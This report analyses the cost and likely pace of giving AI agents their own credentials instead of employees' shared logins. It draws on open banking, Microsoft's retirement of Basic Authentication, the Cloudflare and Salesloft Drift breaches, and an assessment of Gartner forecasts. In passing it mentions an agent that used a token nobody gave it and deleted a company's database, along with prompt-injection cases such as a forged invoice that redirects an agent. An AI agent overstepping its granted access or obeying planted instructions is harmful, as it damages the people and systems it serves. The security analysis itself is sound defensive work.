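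Disruption is the hardest item to predict. If one switch in fifty goes wrong, 140 connections will produce about three failures. If five people lose a day's work in each failure, that adds 120 hours, which is small compared with 1,560. But a single failure in a critical system, such as the one at Cloudflare, could cost more than all the planned work, so an average is of little use to the employer here.

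### What vendors' estimates measure

Published figures for the cost of managing credentials are much larger, but they measure something else. HashiCorp's *Secret sprawl is costing you more than you think* arrives at $936,000 a year for a company with 50 developers. It assumes that each developer spends three hours a week on tasks such as replacing keys and repairing failed deployments, and that an hour costs $120:

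50 × 3 × 52 × $120 = $936,000

HashiCorp adds $520,000 for false alarms, assuming that security staff receive 250 alerts a week and spend 25 minutes on each, and that 80% of the alerts are false.

Both are recurring costs of handling secrets in general, not estimates of what it would cost to move agents off shared logins. A company that made the move would still have some of these costs afterwards. The first result also depends entirely on the three hours, and falls to $312,000 if developers spend one hour a week.

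GitGuardian repeats the estimate for a team of ten, putting it at $172,000 a year, and says this matches what it sees among its customers. The figure relies on HashiCorp's three hours, so it doesn't independently support the estimate. HashiCorp's formula would give $187,200 for ten developers, and GitGuardian suggests the lower figure allows for holidays.

At $120 an hour, the 1,560 hours in the example would coincidentally also cost $187,200. On these assumptions, moving all 140 connections would cost as much in labour as ten developers' routine work on secrets in one year. The comparison leaves out discovery, licences and disruption.

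### Rebuilding everything or starting with part of it

An employer doesn't have to make the whole move at once. Several smaller steps reduce the risk, and each leaves something exposed.

| Step | What improves | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Change the shared passwords and nothing else | Forgotten copies and thieves' copies stop working | Employees can give agents the new passwords |
| Have a broker fill in the login page | The agent never sees the password | The agent can do whatever the account allows, under the employee's name |
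| Have a broker accept only certain requests | The agent can do only what its task needs | The other system still sees only the employee, and the broker holds many secrets |
| Give the agent its own service account | An administrator can stop it separately | It may have more access than the person it works for |
| Keep agents out of the riskiest accounts | The worst mistakes and thefts become less likely | All other accounts, and sessions that employees open for their agents |

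If having a broker fill in the login page takes 8 hours per connection instead of 30, the illustrative company needs 660 + 30 × 8 = 900 hours, a saving of 42%. But the agents would still work in their users' full sessions.

HashiCorp recommends a similar shortcut for applications with passwords in their code. Companies typically start with a helper program that fetches the password from a central store and writes it to a file or setting that the application already reads. Later, they rewrite the application to fetch the password directly. This makes rotation much easier because the new password goes in only one place. But the file is still on the machine, and a coding agent searching the disk for a way around an error could find it, as the agent at PocketOS found the domain token.

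A service account can even make matters worse. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* describes a test with an agent that answered employees' questions about pay. With an ordinary service account, the agent could read every salary in the company and change anyone's pay, which the employee using it could not do. When Okta gave the agent its own identity and the same employee made the same request, the system denied it. Okta designed the test and sells the second arrangement, but svc-finance would cause the same problem for Dana's agent.

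Blocking is quick but hard to enforce when agents and people look alike. The employer could require a physical security key for the payroll administrator's account, so that an agent with the password can't log in by itself. But the administrator can still log in and let an agent use the open browser. A general ban may also increase risk. Gartner (2026) warns that employees who can't do their work with approved tools will probably turn to unapproved ones, which are much riskier.

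A company can avoid some of these problems by doing the full work on its most dangerous connections first. Suppose ten of the 140 can move money or change other people's access, and four of those ten are difficult. They would take 6 × 6 + 4 × 30 = 156 hours, a tenth of the total. The company could put simple brokers in front of the other difficult systems in the meantime, and rebuild those connections when it next has to change the applications. It might never get around to rebuilding them, so each temporary broker needs an owner and an end date.

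Some connections may not be worth replacing. If the supplier's portal posts thirty invoices a month and Dana needs two minutes to download each one, the agent saves her an hour a month. A broker that takes 30 hours to build would take two and a half years to save that much time, even if the supplier never changed the page. Until the supplier offers a better way for the agent to connect, Dana could take the password back and download the invoices herself.

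## What did earlier moves away from shared passwords cost?

Dana's employer can change how the agent logs in to its own accounting system, but it depends on the supplier to change the portal login. Banks and email providers have faced the same problem, because people gave their passwords to ordinary programs long before they gave them to AI agents. Some changes came with years of notice, and others followed a break-in.

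### The objections in the OAuth standard

Most of the problems with shared passwords that Hardt listed in 2012 affect the password's owner, and Dana has all of those at the portal. But one affects the server, which has to keep accepting passwords, despite their weaknesses, as long as programs log in with them. Suppose the administrators of the accounting system want everyone to log in with a physical security key. They can't require one for Dana while her agent needs the password. If the system has a single setting for all users, they can't require one for anybody, and every account stays exposed to the weaknesses of passwords until the last program stops using one.

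The standard also allowed for programs that couldn't change immediately. A program may take the user's password once and exchange it for a long-lived token, so it doesn't have to store the password. Hardt limits this to highly trusted programs and to cases where no better method is available. A replacement for shared passwords and an interim step towards it have existed since 2012.

### Bank passwords in financial apps

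In the United States, apps that track spending long relied on screen scraping to get customers' bank transactions. The customer gives their bank username and password to the app or to a data aggregator, a company that maintains connections to many banks for apps. The aggregator's software then logs in and copies the data. The Kansas City Fed's *Open Banking* notes that the bank may not easily be able to tell whether the account holder is the one logging in, the same difficulty the accounting system has with Dana's agent.

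The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, collected data on this from banks and aggregators. The CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) estimates that by 2022 at least 100 million consumers had let an outside company access their accounts. The aggregators surveyed made these attempts in three ways:

| How the aggregator got in | Share of attempts, 2019 | Share of attempts, 2022 |
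|---|---|---|
| Screen scraping with the customer's password | 80% | 50% |
| An API that still needs the customer's credentials | 20% | 27% |
| An API that needs no customer credentials | under 1% | 24% |

Ten years after the OAuth standard, about three-quarters of attempts still depended on the customer's credentials. The total number of attempts roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022. If the aggregators' shares hold for the whole market, the number of attempts made with customers' credentials grew by about half (2 × 0.77 = 1.54) even as their share fell. A company might likewise report that a growing share of its agents have their own identities, even though more agents than ever run on employees' logins.

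The early progress came from a few very large banks. At the end of 2022, only 5 to 10% of the institutions that held customers' data offered an API that needed no credentials. Every bank with more than $500 billion in assets offered one or was about to, but the share among all banks with more than $10 billion was only 10 to 20%.

Financial Data Exchange's *FDX API Adoption Surges to 114 Million Customer Connections* (2025) reports that connections through the industry's standard API rose from 76 million to about 114 million in a year. That count doesn't measure how many password connections remain. The switch away from passwords is still happening bank by bank. Mastercard, which runs a service that connects apps to banks, announced 11 more moves to OAuth in a notice about connections due to go live in November 2026.

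### What the bank interfaces cost

The CFPB needed cost estimates to justify a rule requiring banks to build these interfaces, and got them from banks, aggregators and small firms.

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| A small institution builds its own interface | 2,600 to 5,200 hours of work, or $247,000 to $494,000 |
| A non-bank with simpler systems builds one | 480 hours, or $46,000 |
| A small institution runs its own interface | $68,000 to $115,000 a year |
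| A large bank builds and runs its own interface | $2 million to $47 million a year, with a median of $21 million |
| A vendor provides the interface | From nothing extra to $24 per account per year |
| A bank has to change its main software supplier | $50,000 to $350,000, plus up to $200,000 to retrieve data from the old one |

The median cost for large banks was only $3.37 a year per account or customer, because they have so many customers. Among the large banks that could separate the costs, the interface for outside apps typically cost 2.3% as much as their existing customer websites and apps. Many smaller banks and credit unions told the CFPB that its estimates were too low for them, and the final rule exempted small institutions. One trade association estimated the cost at up to $100 million in the first year, a figure the CFPB considered overstated.

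Aggregators also had to negotiate access with each bank, which they reported took between 50 and 4,950 staff hours per bank, with a median of 385. The CFPB expected this to fall to about 120 hours once a rule fixed the main terms, and one firm said almost nothing was left to negotiate when a bank used an existing industry standard. Shared standards for agents could save similar work, since without them each pair of companies has to settle the same questions again.

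Dana's supplier probably resembles the non-bank with simpler systems. If an interface for agents took it 480 hours to build, that would be as much time as 16 of the 30-hour brokers in the earlier cost model, excluding upkeep. A supplier with two customers that use agents has little reason to build one. With two hundred, the interface would save far more work than it requires, but the savings would go to the customers rather than to the supplier that paid for it.

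### The dispute over who pays

Banks have the same problem. The CFPB reports that nearly everyone agrees safer methods should replace screen scraping, so the dispute is mostly about money and control.

In 2010, Congress gave consumers a right to their financial data in section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act. It left the details to the CFPB, which finalised its rule only in October 2024. The rule required banks to provide an interface, and letting apps log in with customers' passwords would not count. A customer's permission would lapse after a year unless renewed, and banks could not charge for access. The deadlines ran from April 2026 to April 2030, with smaller institutions last.

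None of those deadlines has taken effect. Banks challenged the rule in court, and some announced that they would charge substantial fees if it fell. Morrison Foerster's *On Reconsideration* (2025) suggests that lobbying against such fees by aggregators and financial technology companies helped persuade the CFPB to start revising the rule in August 2025. The court suspended the compliance dates on 29 October, according to the CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*. The agency had planned to issue an interim rule, but in January 2026 it chose a full rulemaking with public comment, which is slower, CU Times reported in *CFPB shifts to full rulemaking for Section 1033 rewrite* (2026). When the first deadline passed on 1 April, the rule was still on the books but had no practical effect, according to the law firm Cozen O'Connor's *Section 1033 Compliance Date* (2026).

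In August 2026, the CFPB sent a proposed replacement for its open banking rule to the White House for review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB sends new Section 1033 open banking proposal to OIRA for review* (2026). A law firm wrote in June that the agency was considering letting banks charge for data requests after a certain number of free ones, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center*. Berry (2026) reports in *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* that experts expect either banks or financial technology companies to sue, depending on how the fees work.

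Large banks are making API deals with apps even without an enforced deadline, American Banker reports in *On the day of a would-be deadline, open banking is in flux* (2026). They want to end screen scraping, and their customers want the apps. A deadline therefore seems to matter less for the largest institutions than for the thousands of smaller ones, which have less to gain and higher costs per account. The prospect of a rule may still have had some effect, since the CFPB thinks awareness of section 1033 may have encouraged the large banks to build their interfaces.

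Fees could also slow the move away from shared passwords. The CFPB warned that if banks charged for each request, apps would update their data less often. An agent may make hundreds of requests where a person would make ten, so per-request fees would give its owner a strong reason to go back to the login page, which is free.

### Europe's earlier deadline

The European Union required banks to provide access sooner. Its second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) gave licensed companies a right to access customers' payment accounts with the customers' consent. Since September 2019, rules under the directive have required those companies to identify themselves to the bank with a certificate. The bank can build a separate interface for them or let them use its ordinary online banking pages.

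The second option is a useful model for agents because it lets a bank identify the company whose software is visiting, even if the bank hasn't built anything new for it. If the supplier's portal could read such a certificate, its log could record that software had entered through Dana's account, although the software might still have her full access.

Europe's approach did not produce faster growth. Britain, which introduced open banking while these rules applied there, announced its ten-millionth user in July 2024, roughly 15% of the population. The United States had passed 100 million users, about 30%, by 2022 without any such obligation. The CFPB credits screen scraping for the American market's quick growth. Passwords worked at every bank from the first day, which is also why employees use them for agents.

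### Basic Authentication in Exchange Online

Microsoft had more control over its move away from shared passwords than any bank regulator had, because it runs the servers for Exchange Online, its email service for organisations. Under Basic Authentication, a mail program or device logs in to the service with a plain username and password. Microsoft announced in September 2019 that it would replace this method with OAuth, according to EmailCloud's *2026* (2026).

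Microsoft has largely turned off Basic Authentication in Exchange Online. heise online's *Exchange Online* lists seven connection methods that no longer accept it, including those that ordinary mail programs use to fetch messages. The exception is SMTP AUTH, which applications, devices and scripts use to send email. A typical case is an office scanner that emails documents to staff.

Microsoft has announced the end of passwords for SMTP AUTH three times:

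| Announced | Plan |
|---|---|
| April 2024 | End support in September 2025 |
| June 2025 | Reject a small share of logins from 1 March 2026 and all of them by 30 April |
| January 2026 | Turn passwords off by default at the end of December 2026, let administrators turn them back on, and announce a final date in the second half of 2027 |

Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Delays Retirement of Basic Authentication for SMTP AUTH* (2026) attributes the June 2025 change to pressure from customers. In *Updated Exchange Online SMTP AUTH Basic Authentication Deprecation Timeline* (2026), Microsoft says it made the latest change because many customers still struggle to modernise old email systems. Microsoft will name a final date about eight years after its first announcement.

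Microsoft could update its own mail programs, but other companies make the scanners and business applications that send mail, and some of these will never support OAuth. As Hardt's objection would predict, Microsoft has kept password logins available on the server for these last few programs. Customers created after December 2026 will start without password logins. This is easier than removing them for existing customers, since a new customer has no old devices that depend on a password.

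The postponements also had a downside for people who prepared on time. The University of Toronto's *Action Required* (2025) notified staff of the spring 2026 deadline in July 2025. In a later reminder, the university asked anyone who managed an application, device or script that sent email to check how it logged in and change the login method if necessary. About a month before the rejections were due to begin, Microsoft postponed the deadline. Staff who had done the work were more secure, but those who had ignored both notices lost nothing and may take the next deadline less seriously.

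For applications that couldn't use OAuth, one option the university recommended was a Microsoft service called High Volume Email. Neowin's *Microsoft has an update on Exchange Online Basic Auth removal* reports that Microsoft had extended Basic Authentication for that service to 2028. An application that moved there could therefore have exchanged one password login for another, and its owner would have to move it again later.

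### The credentials Cloudflare missed

After a break-in, a company can't postpone replacing its credentials. In October 2023, an attacker broke into the systems of the login company Okta and obtained credentials belonging to Cloudflare, a customer. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, reports that Cloudflare set out to replace all of these credentials, which numbered in the thousands, but missed four (one access token and three service accounts). Even if there were only two thousand, Cloudflare replaced 99.8% of them.

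It skipped the four because staff mistakenly believed that nobody used them. Deleting those credentials would either have broken nothing or revealed the mistake through a failed connection instead of an intrusion. An employer that finds an apparently unused key for svc-finance should therefore disable it.

On 15 November, the attacker used two of the four credentials to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker. They opened pages about replacing secrets and about the response to the Okta break-in. They also used one stolen service account's administrator rights to create a new account that looked like an ordinary employee's, so replacing the stolen credential would no longer have been enough to keep them out.

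Cloudflare's security team received an alert on 23 November and had removed the attacker by the next day. The company then assigned a large part of its technical staff to a project called "Code Red", which lasted from 27 November to 5 January. They replaced every production credential, more than 5,000 of them, and examined 4,893 systems for traces of the attacker. They also reinstalled the software on every machine in the company's global network. The attacker had tried and failed to get into a data centre in Brazil that was not yet in use. Cloudflare sent the equipment back to its manufacturers, and although they found nothing wrong, Cloudflare still replaced it.

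Prince and colleagues don't give the project's cost or staff numbers. A hundred people working full time for six weeks would have spent 24,000 hours, about fifteen times the 1,560 hours in the earlier cost model. Much of the work was searching for things the attacker might have seen or left behind, so the total doesn't estimate the hours needed for rotation alone. It does show how much work a few missed credentials can create.

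### What one Drift customer had to revoke

The theft from Salesloft in August 2025 is closer to the case of an AI agent. Salesloft's product Drift is a chat agent that answers visitors on companies' websites. Cloudflare had connected Drift to Salesforce, where Cloudflare keeps its customer support cases. The connection used OAuth credentials, so no employee had given Drift a password.

An attacker broke into Salesloft, took these credentials and used them to copy data from its customers' Salesforce systems. Cloudflare (2025) says the attack affected hundreds of organisations. Several were security companies, including Zscaler and Palo Alto Networks, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise*.

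The separate credentials helped with the first step of the clean-up. On 20 August, Salesloft revoked the connections between Drift and Salesforce for all its customers at once. If Drift had logged in with employees' passwords, each customer would have had to change those passwords. But the attacker had already copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases on 17 August, in just over three minutes, and Cloudflare learned of the problem only on 23 August.

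Cloudflare disabled the Drift account, revoked its credentials and removed all Salesloft software and browser extensions from its systems. It also disconnected all other outside services from Salesforce, then reconnected them one by one with stricter controls and new secrets, which it now replaces every week. As a precaution, it changed its credentials for other outside services too.

Cloudflare then had to find out what the stolen text contained. Customers sometimes paste keys or passwords into support requests, so it wrote its own tools to search the cases for anything resembling a Cloudflare token. It found 104, saw no sign that anyone had misused them, and replaced them all. On 2 September, ten days after learning of the theft, it notified the affected customers and urged them to replace any other credentials they had shared in a support case.

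A company whose agent vendor is breached should expect the same two jobs, revoking the agent's access and searching the agent's records for other secrets. The search is necessary because workers type passwords into AI tools, as Okta's survey found. Revoking access can also be a large job. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that investigators advised Drift's customers to treat the tokens for every system connected to Drift as stolen, not only those for Salesforce.

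### Why the emergencies were faster

| Change | Duration | Who had to act | Was a replacement ready at the start? | Did anyone enforce a deadline? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bank passwords | Right to data since 2010, still unfinished in 2026 | Thousands of banks and apps, and a few aggregators | At very few banks | No, a court suspended the dates |
| Basic Authentication | Announced in 2019, still unfinished in 2026 | Microsoft, its customers and the makers of their devices and software | Yes, but many older devices couldn't use it | Yes for most connections, no for SMTP AUTH |
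| Cloudflare, 2023 | Six weeks | Mainly one company | Yes, new credentials of the same kind | The company acted at once |
| Drift, 2025 | Ten days at Cloudflare, from learning of the theft to notifying customers | Salesloft and hundreds of customers | Yes, new credentials of the same kind | Salesloft cut the connections itself |

Cloudflare finished in weeks, while banks have not finished after more than a decade, but Cloudflare had an easier job. It mostly replaced one secret with another that worked the same way, so the programs that used them needed new settings but no redesign. It could also disconnect a service first and repair it afterwards, whereas a bank that cut off every app overnight would anger millions of customers.

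The emergency clean-ups therefore give some idea of what a company pays if it leaves shared credentials in place and someone steals them, but they are a poor guide to how long it takes to give agents their own identities. Cloudflare bore nearly all of that cost itself in its 2023 case, whereas the costs of the planned changes fell on many parties, each of which had a reason to wait for somebody else to go first.

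Microsoft could enforce its deadlines where it controlled both ends of the connection or where customers could update their software, but it relented where the remaining work depended on other companies' products. The number of organisations that have to act seems to matter more than the difficulty of the technology. However, these are only four well-known cases, and a company that replaced its shared passwords on schedule would have had little reason to publish an account of it.

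### How agents differ

Agents should be easier to change than scanners. An office may keep a scanner for years after its maker stops updating it, whereas Dana's employer installed her agent recently and its vendor still updates it. If the vendor never supports delegation, the employer can switch to another agent. A few large companies also make the most widely used agents, so a change at one of them could move many users off shared passwords at once. Most apps reach banks through a small number of aggregators, and a change at one aggregator can move many apps in the same way.

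A scanner that sends email needs only a mail server, but an agent typically needs more than one system. Dana's agent uses her mail, the accounting system and the supplier's portal, each with a different owner, and it depends on a shared password until all three support agent identities. Suppose each system independently has a 90% chance of supporting them by a certain date. An agent that uses three systems then has a 73% chance (0.9³) of not needing shared credentials by that date, and one that uses ten has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰).

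The accounting system is like Exchange Online because its owner can introduce a new way to log in and turn the old one off on a set date. The portal is more like a small bank, since Dana's employer can't change anything until another company spends money. An employer that controls most of the systems its agents use might need only months, while one whose agents mainly visit other companies' websites could wait years.

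Agents also need more detailed permissions than financial apps. The American rule mainly covers information, such as a customer's transactions and charges, and a bank can limit an app to reading it. Dana's agent, however, approves payments. If the supplier or the accounting system could only let the agent read everything or do everything, her employer would still have to build the limits itself.

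Banks themselves wanted a replacement for passwords because they worried about security and their customers were already using the apps. A website that earns money from advertising to human visitors may prefer to have no agents at all. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity suggests that some website owners will spend money on keeping agents out before they spend any on building them a separate way in.

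## How well founded are the analyst forecasts?

Banks and Microsoft's customers have spent years replacing shared passwords and still haven't finished. Gartner's forecast about undoing credential sharing with AI agents runs only to 2028. Gartner has also made two related forecasts, about attacks on agents and about fraud.

### What Gartner predicted

The rework forecast comes from Harris and Farahmand (2026), in *Cybersecurity Trend*, a Gartner report dated 14 January. They expect 90% of the organisations that "allow humans to share credentials with AI agents" to "have to make a significant investment to undo this design" by 2028 because of security and compliance problems. Descope quotes the forecast word for word.

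*Astrix Recognized in the 2025 Gartner Emerging Tech Impact Radar* (Mogilevsky, 2025) quotes the attack forecast from a Gartner report of 17 October 2025. Gartner predicts that through 2029 more than half of "successful cybersecurity attacks against AI agents" will "exploit access control issues", with attackers "using direct or indirect prompt injection as an attack vector". In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction to the agent himself. The forged invoice is an example of indirect injection.

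The fraud forecast is known only at second hand. AuthMind (2025), which sells software for monitoring logins, attributes it to the Gartner report *How to Securely Delegate Access From Humans to AI Agents*. According to AuthMind, Gartner estimates that by 2028, 90% of organisations that allow credential sharing will see account takeovers and first-party fraud triple. In an account takeover, an outsider gains control of someone's account. First-party fraud is fraud by the account's real owner, such as disputing a purchase she did make. AuthMind paraphrases Gartner, so it may have omitted a condition or a starting year. NHI Management Group's *AI agent credential sharing breaks identity security assumptions* gives the same figure but takes it from AuthMind, so it adds no confirmation.

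### How the attack forecast changed

Gartner has since reworded the attack forecast. In August, Gartner (2026) predicted that over half of successful attacks on agents would exploit "access control weaknesses and prompt injections by 2029". The announcement of an October briefing, Gartner's *How to Secure AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* (2026), calls prompt injection "a primary attack vector". Astrix's *Beyond the Prompt* gives a shorter version of the forecast that omits prompt injection.

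These changes could decide whether the forecast comes true. Suppose there are 100 successful attacks on agents through 2029. In 40 of them, the attacker uses prompt injection to exploit an access-control fault. Another 25 exploit such a fault without injection, 15 use injection where there is no such fault, and 20 involve neither.

| Version of the forecast | Attacks that count | More than half? |
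|---|---|---|
| October 2025: an access-control fault exploited through injection | 40 | No |
| Astrix's short version: an access-control fault, however exploited | 65 | Yes |
| August 2026, if "and" covers attacks of either kind | 80 | Yes |

The August wording could also mean that each attack must involve both, which would again give 40. Anyone scoring the forecast in 2029 should use the October 2025 version, because it is the earliest and most specific.

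### How such forecasts are made and used

Gartner says its publications consist of opinions and "should not be construed as statements of fact". The public quotations of the three forecasts include no data or calculation that would explain the 90% or 50% figures.

In *The business of expectations* (Pollock and Williams, 2010), a senior analyst says that everything Gartner publishes goes through two peer reviews and a manager, and that up to 17 people may review something controversial. This can catch a weak argument, but it doesn't show where a percentage came from. Pollock and Williams also concluded that Gartner seemed to prepare its predictions less carefully than its rankings of software vendors, and that failed predictions mattered relatively little to it. Their fieldwork is old, so practice may have changed.

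They describe a conference at which a Gartner analyst reviewed his old predictions in front of more than 200 people. He had predicted that distance learning would be a mainstream activity on 80% of campuses by 2001. When he asked who thought this had happened, very few people raised their hands. He then asked who had courses taught partly online, saw a few more hands, and said that "part of it is coming there". In 2028, analysts could similarly defend a forecast that uses a word like "significant".

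*Managed Channels in the Wild Sea of Hype*, a book chapter on industry analysts, takes a more favourable view. It argues that analysts can't verify promises about new technology but can judge systematically which are more likely to come true. This mostly concerns claims made by technology companies, which analysts can question in briefings. It gives less reason to trust a forecast of how many organisations will suffer a certain kind of loss.

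Gartner sells its full reports to clients, and security companies give some of them away to attract customers. Palo Alto Networks prints the attack forecast from Gartner's *Emerging Tech Impact Radar* on a page that also advertises its AI security product. Ping Identity's *Don’t Let Your AI Agents Log In Like People* offers the report behind the fraud forecast and says that Gartner recognises Ping as a vendor of secure delegation. Gartner's own August restatement appeared in a press release in which Gartner predicted that the market for securing AI would grow by 68.7% in 2027, to almost $4.8 billion.

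Radiant Logic, another identity company, advertises a Gartner report by Mezzera, Archambault and colleagues (2026), *2026 Predicts*, to people who will soon have to defend a security budget, telling them that "an outside forecast helps in that room". No vendor would circulate a prediction that credential sharing will turn out to be cheap and harmless, so customers see a biased selection of forecasts, though this does not make those forecasts wrong.

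### Gartner's record

The best available figure for Gartner's accuracy is almost thirty years old. Computerworld's *Then and now . . . do IT analysts ever get it right?* reports that in 1997 Gartner checked 400 of its own "strategic planning assumptions" from 1992 and judged 71% of them accurate. Descope uses the same term for the rework and attack forecasts, so the 1997 check at least covered the same kind of prediction.

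However, Gartner graded its own predictions, and a hit rate means little without knowing how difficult the predictions were. Computerworld points out that a forecaster can be right every time by stating the obvious in general terms. It also found analysts less reliable in new or fast-changing fields, which would include AI agents. Some forecasts correctly predicted a trend but not its timing. In 1991 Gartner expected most leading software-design tools to support object-oriented programming by 1994, but most didn't until 1998.

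In *Tech Predictions Accuracy Challenge* (2015), Ian Campbell of Nucleus Research, a Gartner rival, wrote that he had yet to see a track record from Gartner or its main competitors. He put his own firm's accuracy at 94.2% over 120 predictions, by the firm's own count. Forrester, another large analyst firm, reviews its predictions every year, most recently in *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* SiliconANGLE's *Grading our 2024 enterprise technology predictions* (2024) is another annual review, and says that a good prediction should be testable.

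Gartner has sometimes made its forecasts easier to check. Gartner (2014) attached a "near-term flag" to its predictions, an earlier sign that would show whether events were on course. It expected digital assistants to make more than $2 billion of online purchases on their own by the end of 2016, and the flag was that they would be filling in names, addresses and card details by the end of 2015. Gartner (2026) forecast that 25% of generative AI applications will have at least five minor security incidents a year by 2028, and gave a starting point of 9% in 2025. The public versions of the three forecasts about agents include neither a flag nor a starting point.

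### Will 90% have to rebuild?

The rework forecast depends heavily on what "significant" means. In the earlier cost example, moving all 140 of a company's connections took 1,560 hours and cost $187,200 at $120 an hour. Moving only the ten most dangerous took 156 hours and cost $18,720. If "significant" means more than $50,000, this company counts towards the 90% only if it moves many more than those ten.

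The word "allow" is just as vague. Suppose Dana's employer forbids staff to give agents their passwords but never checks. If that counts as allowing it, the forecast covers nearly every employer with office workers, including many with only one or two agents and little to rebuild. If only a formal decision to permit sharing counts, the forecast covers a smaller group that probably relies more on agents and has more to undo.

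The forecast's phrase "have to" is also ambiguous. It could mean that organisations will have spent the money by 2028, or only that they ought to. Past delays count against the first reading, since most of the leaked credentials that GitGuardian confirmed in 2022 still worked four years later and American banks are still replacing password access. Almost nothing could prove the second reading wrong.

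Descope supports the forecast with GitGuardian's count of more than 28 million new secrets in public code in 2025, and with the deletion of PocketOS's database. Neither is evidence about the cost of rework, because the secrets leaked through published code and the agent at PocketOS used a token that nobody had given it. Descope's own survey of over 400 people who make decisions about identity systems is evidence against the forecast, since only 37% of their organisations had taken an AI project beyond the pilot stage, and ending a pilot may require only a password change.

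Another Gartner forecast limits how far this one can apply. Biometric Update's *AI agents present a big threat, for now* reports that the firm expects organisations to cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. An organisation that cancels its only agent has nothing left to rebuild. If each project independently has a 40% chance of cancellation, a company with one project has a 40% chance of ending up with none, compared with 6% (0.4³) for a company with three. Companies with a single project therefore can't reach the 90% figure unless many of them do the rework before they cancel.

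The forecast is believable for large companies. Gartner expects the average Fortune Global 500 company to use over 150,000 agents by 2028, compared with fewer than 15 in 2025. If even a small share of those ran on employees' logins, undoing it would be a large project. Financial firms in the European Union have a further reason to act, since their rules come close to prohibiting impersonation. But nothing published supports a figure as high as 90% for organisations in general.

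### From 90% to a share of all organisations

The forecast covers only organisations that allow sharing, so it needs a second number before it can describe organisations as a whole. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 31% had agents that worked under human users' identities. Multiplying the two gives

0.31 × 0.90 = 0.279,

or about 28% of organisations.

This is only a rough guide. *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026), the full report on that survey, states that 18% of respondents' organisations used no agents. If the 31% is a share of all respondents, it rises to 38% of those with agents (0.31 ÷ 0.82), and the result becomes 34%. If Gartner's "share credentials" also covers service accounts such as svc-finance, the group could include up to 74% of organisations, and the result could reach 67%.

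The 31% may also have changed a good deal by 2028. Most importantly, the 90% is an opinion, so multiplying it by a survey result shows how many organisations Gartner's forecast would affect but does not test the forecast.

### Is the attack forecast true by definition?

An agent that obeys a planted instruction can do damage only through access it already has. If every such case counts as an "access control issue", so does nearly every harmful prompt injection, and the forecast amounts to a prediction that most successful attacks on agents will use prompt injection.

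A narrower definition would count only cases where the agent had more access than its task required, or where a system failed to check a permission. It would count a forged invoice that gets Dana's agent to change a supplier's bank details, which the agent never needed the right to do, but not one that the agent approves within its limit, because approving invoices is its job. In Muruaga's office and banking tests, most of the attacks that got past strict limits used actions the agent was permitted to take. Better access control should therefore make the forecast less likely to come true under the narrow definition, because the attacks it stops are the ones that definition counts.

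The forecast could fail even under the broad definition, because an attacker can steal an agent's credentials without deceiving the agent. The thieves who took tokens from Salesloft Drift did this, and they reached hundreds of organisations. The result also depends on whether one counts attacks or victims. Suppose there are 50 injection attacks on one company each, and one token theft that affects 500 companies. Injection accounts for 98% of the attacks (50 of 51) but only 9% of the victims (50 of 550). Gartner's wording refers to attacks, which makes the forecast more likely to be right.

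Nobody has published a current count of successful attacks. The injections against Comet and GitHub's server were demonstrations by researchers, which may or may not count as successful attacks. In Baron's report, 81% of respondents agreed that prompt manipulation could make an agent reveal credentials, but this measures concern rather than incidents. Models have become much harder to deceive since Gartner made the forecast. If that continues, attackers may turn to stolen tokens, and Astrix's shortened version of the forecast could come true while Gartner's original does not.

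Some well-known incidents don't count toward the forecast, because it covers only attacks against agents. In July 2026, for example, Forrester commented on a case in which an OpenAI evaluation became a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents in that case were the attackers.

### Could fraud triple at 90% of organisations?

The fraud forecast is the hardest to believe. Account takeovers can't triple at an organisation that had none in the starting year. If more than a tenth of the organisations that allow sharing had none, the forecast is wrong no matter how much takeovers rise at the rest.

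This forecast may also concern a different group from the rework forecast. Ping Identity quotes the underlying report on the value of agents in "consumer-facing digital business", and account takeovers and first-party fraud are mainly problems for banks, shops and other companies with many customer accounts. "Organisations that allow sharing" could therefore mean businesses whose customers give agents their passwords. In that case, the 31% from the Cloud Security Alliance would be the wrong number to combine with this forecast.

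There are good reasons to expect some increase. An agent's copy of a password gives thieves one more place to steal it from, and a customer whose agent shops under her login can more easily deny a purchase she made herself. But the available evidence doesn't suggest a tripling. In VentureBeat's survey, companies with some credential sharing were about 1.6 times as likely to report an incident or near miss as those without. That comparison covers all kinds of incidents, and it counts the companies affected, not how often each was attacked.

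Account takeovers could also triple for reasons other than credential sharing. Gartner (2025) predicted in March that by 2027 AI agents would halve the time attackers need to exploit exposed accounts. Criminals can use those agents against companies that forbid credential sharing as well as those that allow it. Suppose takeovers rise from 100 to 300 a year at a bank that allows sharing and from 100 to 280 at a similar bank that doesn't. The forecast of a tripling would be right about the first bank, but sharing would explain only 20 of its 200 extra takeovers.

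Gartner has also predicted a steep fall in account takeovers. Mezzera and colleagues expect that by 2029 machines will handle all access to systems, so people will no longer log in themselves, and that this will reduce takeovers by 80%. If takeovers had tripled from 100 to 300 by 2028, an 80% cut would leave 60 in 2029. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, since they may cover different organisations and start from different years. But the 2029 forecast would require every supplier's portal and every old office system to change within about three years, and Microsoft has needed longer than that just to stop scanners from using passwords.

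### Rival forecasts and sceptics

Forrester's prediction is much easier to check. According to its *Predictions 2026*, an agentic AI deployment will cause a public breach in 2026 and lead to employees losing their jobs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Forrester* reports analyst Paddy Harrington's reasoning that agents without proper guardrails may sacrifice accuracy for speed. One breach followed by dismissals, anywhere in the world, would make the prediction true. The prediction is compatible with all three of Gartner's forecasts but lends little support to any of their percentages.

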